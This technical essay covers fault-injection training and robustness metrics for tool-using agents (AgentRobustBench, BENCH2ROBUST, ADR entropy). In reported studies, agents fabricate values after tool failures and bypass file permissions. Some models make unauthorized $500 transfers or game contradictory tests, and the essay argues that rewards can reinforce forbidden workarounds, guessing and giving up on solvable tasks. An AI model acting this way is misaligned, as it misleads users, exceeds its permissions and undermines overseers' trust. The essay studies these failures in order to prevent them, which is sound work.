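| Response | The fault clears | Only a substitute tool works | No permitted tool works |
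|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | right | wastes steps | wastes steps |
| Switch to a permitted substitute | works, but unnecessary | right | fails |
| Invent a result | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Exceed permissions | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Stop and report honestly | too early | too early | right |

An agent can rarely tell from the first error message which column applies. A sensible agent therefore checks whether its request went through, retries a few times, looks for a substitute, and stops when it has no permitted options left.

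In the last column, the shop's usual reward gives an honest report 0 because the order hasn't changed. It would give 1 to a forbidden method that produced the right order, because the automatic check covers only the final database and what the agent told the customer.

### More persistence, slightly better judgment

For AgentRobustBench, Zhou and colleagues took 199 single-request tasks from five older benchmarks and disturbed them in 22 ways. They traced each kind of disturbance to a reported software bug or a published study. The table shows how much accuracy 21 models typically lost.

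| What changes | Kinds | Example | Typical loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests and descriptions | 4 | a misspelled request | under 5 points |
| The set of tools | 6 | a decoy with the same name as the right tool | 10 to 20 points |
| Advertised cost or speed | 6 | a costly tool whose name suggests a bargain | about 40 points |
| The tool's response | 6 | a timeout, a rate limit or refused access | about 30 points |

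Larger models were not reliably more robust. Runtime errors, the last row of the table, cost Qwen3-32B 37.7 points and the smaller Qwen3-8B 29.3.

Zhou and colleagues' fixed training mix, ToolRL-DR, contained no runtime errors and equal shares of the other 16 kinds of disturbance. They compared the resulting 3B model with one trained the same way on clean examples. In the runtime tests, the score depended on what the model did after its first call failed. These tests paired each of 199 tasks with each of six kinds of error, for a total of 1,194 tests per model.

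| Next step after the error | Clean training | Randomized training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct call | 386 | 492 |
| Wrong call | 428 | about 462 |
| No call | 380 | about 240 |

Failures fell from 808 to 702, but the model's tendency to retry increased more than its accuracy when it did. It made another call in 80% of tests, up from 68%, and 52% of those calls were correct, up from 47%. Zhou and colleagues also attribute the improvement to more persistent retrying.

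The scoring also favors persistence. A correct retry earns full credit and giving up earns none, even when the error was a refusal of access (status code 401 or 403). A real refusal often lasts until someone fixes the credentials or grants permission, so retrying is usually pointless. Tests with these refusals accounted for 22 of the 106 additional successes. Qwen3-8B made the correct call after 66.8% of timeouts but only 3.5% of refusals. If it often stopped after a refusal and reported that it had no access, many owners of real services would prefer that to a retry.

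Training on one kind of disturbance helped somewhat with another. Training on altered requests and decoy tools raised accuracy under misleading descriptions of cost and speed from 18.8% to 23.0%. Accuracy reached 30.3% when a training set of the same size included those misleading descriptions. Training with faults doesn't always increase tool use, since NoisyAgent made fewer tool calls than an agent trained without noise.

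### Retry, switch or impossible

BENCH2ROBUST's training includes cases in which stopping is the right answer, which AgentRobustBench doesn't test. Chen and colleagues assigned each training episode to one of three scenarios, which match the three columns of the first table. In a retry episode, the original tools remain usable despite random faults. In a switch episode, the program blocks one of several equivalent tools throughout. In an impossible episode, it blocks every route to a solution. The blocks are fixed in advance, so an agent can't get through a switch episode by retrying the blocked tool.

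In one task, a customer wanted to exchange a coffee machine and a laptop. The order lookup failed with an error about an unknown field. The trained agent switched to a tool that lists all of a customer's orders, gathered the remaining details with other tools and completed the exchange. The untrained model received a garbled response to its first call and immediately transferred the customer to a human, although it could have looked up the account by email. The two runs had different random faults, so this example doesn't prove that training caused the difference.

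Training had five phases, and the agent had to meet a set of conditions before moving to the next one.

| Phase | Retry / switch / impossible | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% / 0% / 0% | average reward above 0.25 for three iterations |
| 2 | 80% / 20% / 0% | switching and success rates both above 25% |
| 3 | 60% / 40% / 0% | the same |
| 4 | 40% / 50% / 10% | hands over more than 50% of impossible episodes, takes fewer than 15 turns, and gets no worse at solvable ones |
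| 5 | 30% / 45% / 25% | final phase, which ends early if the agent keeps handing over too often |

These are performance gates like ADR's, but they change the mix of scenarios instead of moving the end of a numerical range. This suits faults that differ in type. Chen and colleagues did not compare the phases with a fixed mix, so their results don't show whether the gates helped.

The 4B model was tested on 402 shop tasks that it had not seen in training, with and without its recovery memory, which also contains rules for when to retry, switch or hand over.

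| Model | Clean | Faults, original tools | Faults, with extra substitute tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Untrained, with memory | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| Trained | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| Trained, with memory | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

Training alone raised success under faults by 6 to 7 points, so the model retained some recovery skill without the memory text. But giving the untrained model that text helped more than training did. When both models had it, training added only 3.9 points with the original tools and 1.9 with the substitutes. The 1.9-point gain is smaller than the variation between test runs, and each figure for a trained model comes from a single training run. The skill also transferred weakly. Without a memory for the new domain, the trained model gained 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on a separate test of tool calling.

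When Chen and colleagues trained without the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, training collapsed and persistence became harmful. The repetition rate passed 80%, even though the reward falls by half after three identical calls and to zero after four. The repetition penalty may have come too late to help, since GRPO provides no learning signal when every rollout in a group scores zero.

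### A reward with no credit for stopping

BENCH2ROBUST's reward is up to 1 for a completed task, with deductions for long or repetitive rollouts. For an unfinished task, it is

0.3 × (required actions completed ÷ all required actions) × repetition factor

The repetition factor is 1 unless the agent repeats itself. This partial credit is useful because, without it, every rollout would have received the same reward on 38% of the training tasks. Chen and colleagues deliberately left a reward for stopping correctly out of the formula, because it might teach the agent to stop too soon.

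In an impossible episode, this reward slightly favors guessing. Suppose an agent has completed two of four required actions when it finds that every remaining route is blocked. An honest report leaves its reward at 0.15. If it instead guesses the details of a third action correctly, its reward rises to 0.225. A wrong guess doesn't lower the reward, although in a real shop it might change the wrong order.

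The instruction to stop came from the memory, and it allows the agent to hand a customer to a human only after trying retries and substitutes. During training, the share of episodes that the agent handed over rose from 23.7%, before any were impossible, to 33.3% in later phases. This increase doesn't show that the agent's judgment improved. If a quarter of the later episodes were impossible, the agent could have reached that share by handing over all of those and only 11% of the solvable ones, a clear improvement, or by handing over half of the impossible ones and 28% of the solvable ones, which would mean it gave up on solvable tasks more often than before. Chen and colleagues present the figure only as a training diagnostic. They left impossible episodes out of the final tests because the benchmark's scorer gives no credit for them.

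### Recovery taught by demonstration

Agents can also learn recovery by imitation, but the examples must include failures. In AgentRobustBench, a 3B model trained to imitate clean examples was right on 60% of clean tasks but on only 2% after a runtime error, compared with 37% for the model it started from.

Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, built more than 50,000 examples that include recoveries. They cut off recorded attempts at the point where a tool failed and had GPT-5 write what a good agent would do next. At run time, their system also looks up the most similar of about 55 stored failures and follows its remedy. With a 12B model, the agent recovered from 90% of failures, up from 24%. Without the lookup, it recovered from 61%. False claims of success fell from 71% of failures to 17%.

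These gains are large, but GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the answers, so the scores partly measure how well the smaller model learned to recover in ways GPT-5 rates highly. One advantage of imitation over a completion reward is that a demonstration can end with the agent stopping and admitting that it can't finish the task, and the model learns from it like any other.

### When agents invent results

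In the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, agents facing persistent faults gave false answers more often after few retries than after many. Agents that retried a visibly failing call at most once gave a false answer in 20.7% of runs. Those that retried it three or more times did so in 7.0% and reported failure honestly in 82.2%. Part of the reason is that the first group includes silent faults. Agents usually accepted a bad result when they first saw it and built an answer on it, which Kaynar and colleagues call silent ingestion.

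Telling an agent to be honest doesn't help if it hasn't noticed the problem. An instruction never to invent values reduced false answers from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but when results were partial, the rate rose from 38% to 40%. Written reasoning helped more generally. When Kaynar and colleagues made the agents act without writing out their reasoning, false answers rose to 25.6%, although the share of correct answers barely changed.

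They also tested a monitor, a stronger model that watched the agent after an error and used short programs to check its answer against the tool results. The monitor raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut false ones to 10.8%. It helped much less with partial results, where false answers fell from 38.3% to 32.1%. If the agent receives only half the rows and totals them correctly, the total matches the tool results, so the check finds no error.

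*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks on which the only good outcome was for the model to admit failure. Each task asked for a value, such as an account balance, that only one tool could supply, and the tool never returned anything usable. The main test used Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions like those of a deployed agent. In 97 of 688 responses (14.1%), the model stated a value it did not have or gave a false reason for withholding one.

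None of the responses were dishonest when the tool returned an error, but 45.3% were when it reported success and blanked out the value. This is partly encouraging for fault training, because programmers could convert many of these hidden failures into explicit errors before the agent sees them. However, an agent trained only on explicit errors would get little practice with the failures that are most likely to make it invent something.

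Sethi and colleagues then required the model to state, in one line before its answer, whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed. This reduced dishonest responses from 97 to 6. An instruction to verify the result, without a named way to report failure, still left 45. The status line explicitly allows the model to report failure instead of answering, an option that the prompts of nine common agent frameworks did not provide. However, the tool failed in every test, so a model that always declared failure would have scored perfectly. The status line would also probably help less with Kaynar and colleagues' partial results, which are harder to recognize as failures than a blanked-out balance.

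### Getting around a restriction

An agent can also get a genuine result by a method it should not use. Kaynar and colleagues ran tasks in which the computer's permission settings prevented the agent from reading a file. They normally stopped agents from changing those settings. When they lifted this ban, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on these tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while that of the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 0% to 4.2%.

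They counted these as correct recoveries, which is reasonable in a test where the blocked file was just a fault to repair. On a company's computer, though, someone may have restricted the file on purpose. The agent would act and answer the same way in both cases, so a reward based only on the final answer can't distinguish a repair from a breach. The result also suggests that more capable agents will find more of these routes.

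*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found clearer violations in simulated services. In one task, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required verification tool was missing but made unauthorized $500 transfers anyway. Better fault detection alone would not have prevented the transfers, because the agents had already noticed the problem.

Letting agents stop and report a problem can make them much less likely to take shortcuts. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so they could pass only by taking a shortcut. GPT-5 passed 54% of one set of these tasks and o3 passed 49%. When the models could stop and flag the problem for a human, their pass rates fell to 9% and 12%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, and it lowered scores on ordinary tasks only slightly. All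 these models are from 2025, and the experiment involved contradictory tests rather than broken tools, but in both situations the agent has to choose between taking a shortcut and stopping honestly.

### Why severe faults favor workarounds

GRPO compares each rollout with the others in its group, so the advantage a workaround receives depends on how many honest attempts succeed. Suppose eight agents attempt the bottle errand under mild faults. Six complete it honestly, one completes it by a forbidden method and one fails. Each success, honest or not, has an advantage of about +0.38, so training reinforces the forbidden method no more than the honest ones.

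Now suppose the permitted tool is down for the whole task. Seven agents stop and explain the problem, and one completes the change by the forbidden method. The rewards are seven zeros and a one, so the forbidden method has an advantage of +2.65 and each honest report has −0.38. Training therefore reinforces the forbidden method seven times as strongly as in the previous case and discourages the seven correct responses.

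This can happen even when workarounds are rare at first. If each rollout has a 1% chance of finding one, about one in 13 groups of eight rollouts will contain at least one. Groups without a workaround contribute nothing because all their rewards are zero, so nearly all the learning on these tasks comes from the few groups that have one.

Training can reinforce invented results in the same way when a guess might pass the check. If an agent can't look up which of four items the customer means, choosing at random earns an average reward of 0.25, while admitting that it doesn't know earns 0. Under milder faults, more honest attempts succeed, and these usually earn more than guesses.

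An ADR gate could make the problem worse. It counts any rollout that passes the check as a success, so an agent that relied on workarounds would appear to cope, and the gate would widen the range toward faults under which even fewer honest attempts could succeed. Designers can prevent some of this by making forbidden actions technically impossible, as Kaynar and colleagues did with file permissions in their main experiment. They can also penalize any forbidden action that appears in the agent's record. Setting the rollout's reward to zero isn't enough, because all eight rewards would then be equal and training would not discourage the forbidden action.

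This argument follows from the reward formula, but training with tool faults has not yet provided direct evidence for it. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues counted unauthorized actions before and after training. The experiments with file permissions and impossible programming tasks show that models will take unauthorized routes, but not that fault training makes them do so more often.

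### Should training reward stopping?

The obvious remedy is to reward an agent for stopping when it should. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes a simple version for models that solve reasoning problems. The model can end an attempt at any point by producing a special stop symbol, which earns a fixed reward *r* (0 < *r* ≤ 1). The size of *r* controls how often the model stops.

If a completed task earns 1, a failed one earns 0 and stopping earns *r*, an agent does better on average to stop whenever its probability of success is below *r*. This creates a risk that the agent will learn to give up early. The untrained 4B model in BENCH2ROBUST completed 20.1% of its tasks under faults. With *r* = 0.3, it would have earned more on average by stopping at once, even if most of the tasks were solvable. Once every rollout in a group stopped, GRPO would provide no training signal to try again. With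 the recovery memory, the same model completed 36.9% of its tasks, so continuing would have earned more on average.

An agent that can stop after a failed attempt might avoid this choice by trying first, but some attempts can't be undone. In one AgentAbstain task, seven models canceled a customer's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. An agent may also run out of steps before it can report the problem.

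A better scheme would reward stopping only when the task is impossible. The training program controls which tools are blocked, so it can identify these cases. An honest stop could then earn 1 in an impossible episode and 0 in a solvable one. This still encourages the agent to give up if impossible episodes are too common. Suppose they make up 25% of training and the agent completes 20% of the solvable ones when it tries. An agent that always stops earns an average reward of 0.25, while one that never stops earns 0.15. If only 10% are impossible, the averages are 0.10 and 0.18, so the agent does better by trying. Designers should therefore add impossible episodes late and keep them rare until the agent can handle solvable faults, much as Chen and colleagues did in their fourth phase.

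Severe faults make early stopping more likely in another way. When an agent rarely succeeds at solvable tasks, many groups of attempts contain only failures, whether the agent stopped early or kept trying, so those groups don't discourage stopping. But when a task is impossible, any group in which the agent stops early in some attempts and not in others will encourage stopping. Training would then teach the agent to stop without teaching it to keep trying when a task is solvable.

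The reward should also depend on whether the agent's report is true. An agent that stops but tells the customer that shop policy forbids the change has still misled them. Sethi and colleagues suggest using their status line as a training target. A training program could compare the line with its own record of injected faults and penalize both a false "OK" and a false "failed", so that an agent would gain nothing by declaring failure every time. They have not yet tried this in training.

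AgentAbstain tests for both errors. It contains 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should complete one task in each pair, but a single change in the other means that it should refuse or ask for clarification. The change might be a missing detail, contradictory evidence or a failed tool. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always stops or always acts scores zero.

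The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should complete and 59.1% of those they should not. In the pairs with a tool failure, scores ranged from 25.1% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 76.1% for GPT-5.5. Most of these models therefore stopped too rarely, whereas the small models in AgentRobustBench and BENCH2ROBUST often gave up on solvable tasks. A reward for stopping that suits one kind of model could harm the other.

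Completing tasks and stopping when appropriate also seem to be largely separate skills. Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro on pairs (59.4%), but it was better at stopping (79.0% against 65.4%) and worse at completing tasks (76.5% against 90.5%). Within each model, completing one member of a pair was, if anything, slightly associated with failing to stop on the other. A gate based only on completed tasks would therefore not detect changes in how well an agent stops, so designers would need a separate threshold for stopping.

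## Does the width of the range measure robustness?

The width of an agent's range is a useful sign of progress within one training run, because ADR widens a range only when the agent performs well enough at its edge. But it is a poor general measure of robustness. The width also depends on the units, the thresholds and the available tools, and two agents with the same range can have very different success rates inside it.

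### Freezing a policy to measure its range

To compare the ADR entropy of its ADR policies with that of policies trained on manual ranges, OpenAI froze the weights of each manual policy and let ADR adjust the ranges until they stopped changing. The resulting entropy was −0.348 nats per dimension for the block policy and −0.569 for the Rubik's cube policy. The manual block policy fell between the small and medium ADR policies in both entropy and score on the real robot.

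OpenAI calls these figures upper bounds without explaining why. The likely reason is that a frozen policy can often handle conditions somewhat beyond the ranges it trained on. The procedure also overstates what the policy can handle. A boundary moves outward after every pass, so it stops at a value where the policy has missed the high threshold. Because each test fixes only one parameter, the final ranges can also include combinations the policy can't handle.

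OpenAI's comparison also mixes two quantities. It reports the widths reached during training for the ADR policies, but the widths that a frozen policy survived for the manual ones. A training width can understate an agent's ability, because each widening of the range takes many test rollouts. It can also overstate that ability if the agent has forgotten how to handle a condition since its last test. A fair comparison would require freezing both agents, resetting the ranges and running the same fresh tests on each.

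A simpler solution is to report the training width separately and test every agent under the same conditions. Gupta, Lum and colleagues (2026) did this in *EigenDEXplore*, where they trained a simulated hand to turn a cube. Their method, which makes the fingers explore in coordinated patterns taken from human hands, widened the ranges earlier in training than independent finger movements did. At a fixed entropy of −0.5, it averaged 12.3 successes in a row, compared with 8.8. The second result is the evidence of better performance, because both kinds of policy were tested under the same conditions.

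### Seconds or milliseconds?

ADR entropy averages the logarithms of the range widths, which adjusts for the number of parameters but not for their units. Suppose a designer varies eight fault settings, one of which is a delay of 0 to 2 seconds. Writing that range as 0 to 2,000 milliseconds multiplies its width by 1,000 and adds ln(1000)/8, or about 0.86, to the entropy. That is about two thirds of the increase between OpenAI's small and XXL policies for the block task, although the agent and its training haven't changed.

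Published entropy figures from different projects are therefore not comparable. *DeXtreme* reports a best entropy of about −0.2, slightly below the −0.135 of OpenAI's medium policy. Yet its ADR policy averaged more than 20 successes on each day of testing, while OpenAI's medium policy averaged 3.2. The two projects used different robot hands and different parameters, which in *DeXtreme* include probabilities, scaling factors and amounts of noise.

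Changes in entropy within one setup don't have this problem, because a change of units adds the same constant to the entropy before and after. But a change of scale, such as measuring delay by its logarithm, can still reverse a ranking. A designer might reasonably choose that scale, since going from 1 to 2 seconds may matter more than going from 29 to 30.

| | Agent that tolerates more faults | Agent that tolerates longer delays |
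|---|---|---|
| Fault rate | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Delay | 1 to 10 s | 1 to 30 s |
| Entropy, delay in seconds | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Entropy, logarithm of delay | −0.04 | −0.19 |

Dividing each width by a reference width, such as the range seen in deployment, removes the units. An entropy of zero then means the ranges are, on average, as wide as the reference. The designer still has to choose the scale and justify the reference.

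### One weakness among eight

Even when each range is expressed as a fraction of a reference range, which removes the units, averaging can hide a serious weakness in one setting. Suppose one agent copes with half of the reference range on each of eight settings. Its entropy, the average logarithm of these fractions, is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. Another agent that copes with 80% of the range on seven settings and only 1.9% on the eighth has about the same entropy. If the eighth setting is the share of stale prices, with a reference range of 0 to 10%, the second agent fails as soon as about one price in 500 is out of date.

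If the agent can't cope with any stale prices, that range has zero width and the entropy is minus infinity, however well the agent handles everything else. Leaving stale prices off the list would make the entropy finite and could turn the worst possible score into the best. The smallest width, reported with the name of its setting, would be harder to manipulate this way and would show designers what to fix.

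### The same agent can have several widths

The step size affects the final width. Suppose an agent succeeds at least 80% of the time up to a fault rate of 0.12, and its success rate falls slowly beyond that. If the high threshold is 0.8 and sampling noise is negligible, ADR stops widening the range at 0.13 with steps of 0.01, at 0.15 with steps of 0.05, and at 0.20 with steps of 0.10.

The success threshold matters even more. If the threshold in BENCH2ROBUST is 50%, the untrained model passes at a fault rate of 5% and the trained model with memory passes at rates up to 20%. If the threshold is 60%, the untrained model fails at every rate tested and the trained one passes only at rates up to 10%.

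The result also depends on how an agent can recover, since the untrained model did much better under faults when Chen and colleagues gave it substitute tools. At the same nominal fault rate of 40%, the trained model succeeded 52.2% of the time when a rollout could contain at most three random faults and 41.8% when it could contain up to seven, though the looser limit also allowed three faults in a row on the same tool instead of one. The width of a range therefore depends on the tools and test rules as well as the agent.

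### Two agents with the same range

Plotting success against the fault rate gives much more information than a width. Consider two agents tested with steps of 0.05, a high threshold of 0.8 and a low threshold of 0.5:

| Fault rate | Agent with a steep curve | Agent with a flat curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 85% |
| 0.10 | 93% | 84% |
| 0.20 | 82% | 81% |
| 0.25 | 62% | 79% |
| 0.40 | 20% | 74% |

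Both agents pass at a fault rate of 0.20. Both ranges stop at 0.25, where neither agent does well enough to widen its range or badly enough to narrow it, so the ranges have the same width. But the steep agent scores 13 points higher when the tools work, and the flat agent scores 54 points higher at a fault rate of 0.40. If a service alternates between these two conditions, the flat agent completes more tasks only if the service spends more than about 19% of its time at the higher fault rate.

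The starting range can also change the width. If ADR began with a range of 0 to 0.40, it would narrow the steep agent's range but leave the flat agent's alone, because the flat agent's 74% is above the low threshold. The two ranges would no longer have the same width, although neither agent had changed.

Researchers already use such curves for image classifiers. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) describes a robustness–perturbation curve, which gives the share of images a classifier still labels correctly as the permitted distortion grows. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) shows that the choice of level can heavily bias a comparison made at only one level of distortion. An image curve can never rise, because each point counts only images labeled correctly under every distortion up to that size. Agents, however, sometimes do worse with half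 a tool result than with none, so a curve for tool faults can rise, and designers need to test intermediate values too.

A single test point can also be too easy to separate agents. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured success with faults as a share of success without them. They tested 15 models at a fault probability of 0.2, and most scored near the maximum. In BENCH2ROBUST, with faults in up to 40% of calls, success fell in 69 of 70 combinations of model and test set, by as much as 46.7 points. The models and faults differed, so the two results can't be combined into one curve of success against fault rate, but they show why a good score at one setting is weak evidence about harsher ones.

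When a buyer or regulator needs one number, the highest fault rate at which an agent still meets a stated success rate is easier to interpret than entropy. At a success rate of 80%, that number is 0.20 for both agents above. At 90%, it is 0.10 for the steep agent, and the flat agent falls short even without faults. Reporting the number at two or three success rates would show most of the difference between the agents.

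### Consistency over repeated runs

Average success also doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. Suppose one agent completes each task in four runs out of five, while another always completes the same 80% of tasks and never the rest. Both have a success rate of 80%, but users can learn which tasks not to give the second agent.

Rabanser and colleagues measure this by running each task five times and calculating (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. Averaged over tasks, the first agent scores 0.36 and the second scores 1. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate. With only five runs, an agent that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.2 on average, although the formula is meant to give it zero.

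For tests with faults, designers should say whether they repeat the same faults or draw new ones. Repeating them measures how much the agent's own behavior varies. If new ones are drawn, results also vary with which calls happen to fail, which is closer to what a user experiences.

### ReliabilityBench's combined measure

Gupta combined consistency, reworded requests and tool faults in ReliabilityBench. The central measure is a reliability surface, R(*k*, ε, λ). It gives the average probability that an agent completes a task in all of *k* runs when the rewording has strength ε and the faults have level λ. The volume under this surface summarizes it in one number:

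V = ∫∫∫ R(*k*, ε, λ) d*k* dε dλ

where ε and λ run from 0 to 1, and *k* runs from 1 to a chosen maximum. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the volume was 0.900 for ReAct agents, which alternate between reasoning and calling tools, and 0.875 for Reflexion agents, which also reflect on their failures.

The surface is a good idea, but the experiment covers very little of it. Gupta tested only *k* = 2, three values of ε up to 0.2, and two values of λ, 0 and 0.2. These six points can't determine the volume as defined, so the published figures must be some kind of average over them. Each kind of agent ran 240 episodes on 20 tasks. Even if the episodes were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points, more than the 2.5-point lead.

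Each fault level also has its own mix of faults. Stale data appears at 0.2 but not at 0.1 or 0.3, so an agent that trusts old prices might do better at the "heavy" level than at the "medium" one. Gupta gives the ReAct agents' loss as 0.38 per 0.1 of λ, but the reported drop of 7.5 points between 0 and 0.2 works out to 0.38 per whole unit of λ, a tenth as steep.

A volume also shares entropy's weakness, because strong results in one region can offset failures in another. It gives equal weight to every fault level, including those no working service would reach. Gupta also defines a critical threshold, the point where reliability drops below an acceptable level. A surface with three inputs has many such points, since an agent may tolerate more faults when requests are clear. A table of the acceptable input combinations would be more useful than any single threshold.

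### What replaces width when faults have no order?

When faults have no order, designers can report success separately for each type, as *AgentCheck* does for its twelve types. An agent using Gemini passed 96 of 120 tests (80%). It passed all 40 tests of execution faults and 37 of 40 security tests, but only 19 of 40 tests of data quality. A shop owner worried about wrong prices would learn far more from the data-quality result than from the total.

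Designers can still summarize the profile, for example by reporting the number of failure types that meet the standard, together with the worst result. If they know how common each type is in deployment, they can also calculate a weighted average. But the number of types depends on how designers divide the failures. Splitting timeouts into short and long ones adds a type without making the agent more capable.

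The entropy of a mix of fault types has the same problem. This version has no units and can't be negative, but it measures how varied the training was, and an agent can train on a perfectly even mix and still fail on every type. In their robot experiments, Tiboni and colleagues measure breadth and ability separately, reporting both the entropy of the training distribution and success over the full range of conditions.

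For silent faults, designers should follow He and colleagues and also report how often the agent received evidence against a false result, and whether that evidence arrived before the agent acted.

### What a usable report would state

An invented report for the steep agent might contain these entries:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Condition and unit | Probability of a timeout per tool call, 0 to 0.40, with one retry enough to clear it |
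| Standard | The order is correct in at least 80% of rollouts |
| Clean performance | 98% |
| Success curve | 93% at 0.10, 82% at 0.20, 62% at 0.25, 20% at 0.40 |
| Fault types absent from training | Stale price 44%, expired credential 71% |
| Tools and limits | One backup catalog, three retries per call, 30 turns |
| Faults delivered | At a rate of 0.10, 34% of rollouts contained at least one |
| Uncertainty | 1,000 rollouts per fault rate, three training runs |

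The report should identify the fault types absent from training, because a high score on familiar faults may reflect practice with those particular error messages. Zhou and colleagues kept runtime errors out of training and also took their test tasks from outside the training data. The report should also list the faults actually delivered, because some runs meant to contain faults may have none, as happened to Iannillo and colleagues.

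An agent that succeeds in 82% of 400 independent rollouts may not have met an 80% standard, because its true success rate could plausibly be lower than 80%. Ruling that out at the usual 95% confidence level would take about 1,000 rollouts at that observed rate. Iannillo and colleagues report a close result well by including its confidence interval. Their larger model's completion rate under faults was 4.4 percentage points lower than the smaller one's, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 9.3, so the true difference could be zero.

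Grading can also introduce errors. When Kaynar and colleagues had two language models classify how agents behaved after a fault, the agreement score was only 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the models compared final answers with known correct ones, the score was 0.91. Designers should therefore base the main success rate on checkable outcomes and treat labels such as "recovered gracefully" as secondary.

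A margin of error calculated from one trained agent's rollouts applies only to that agent. To show that a training method makes agents more robust, designers need to repeat the training, as Gupta, Lum and colleagues did with five runs per method.
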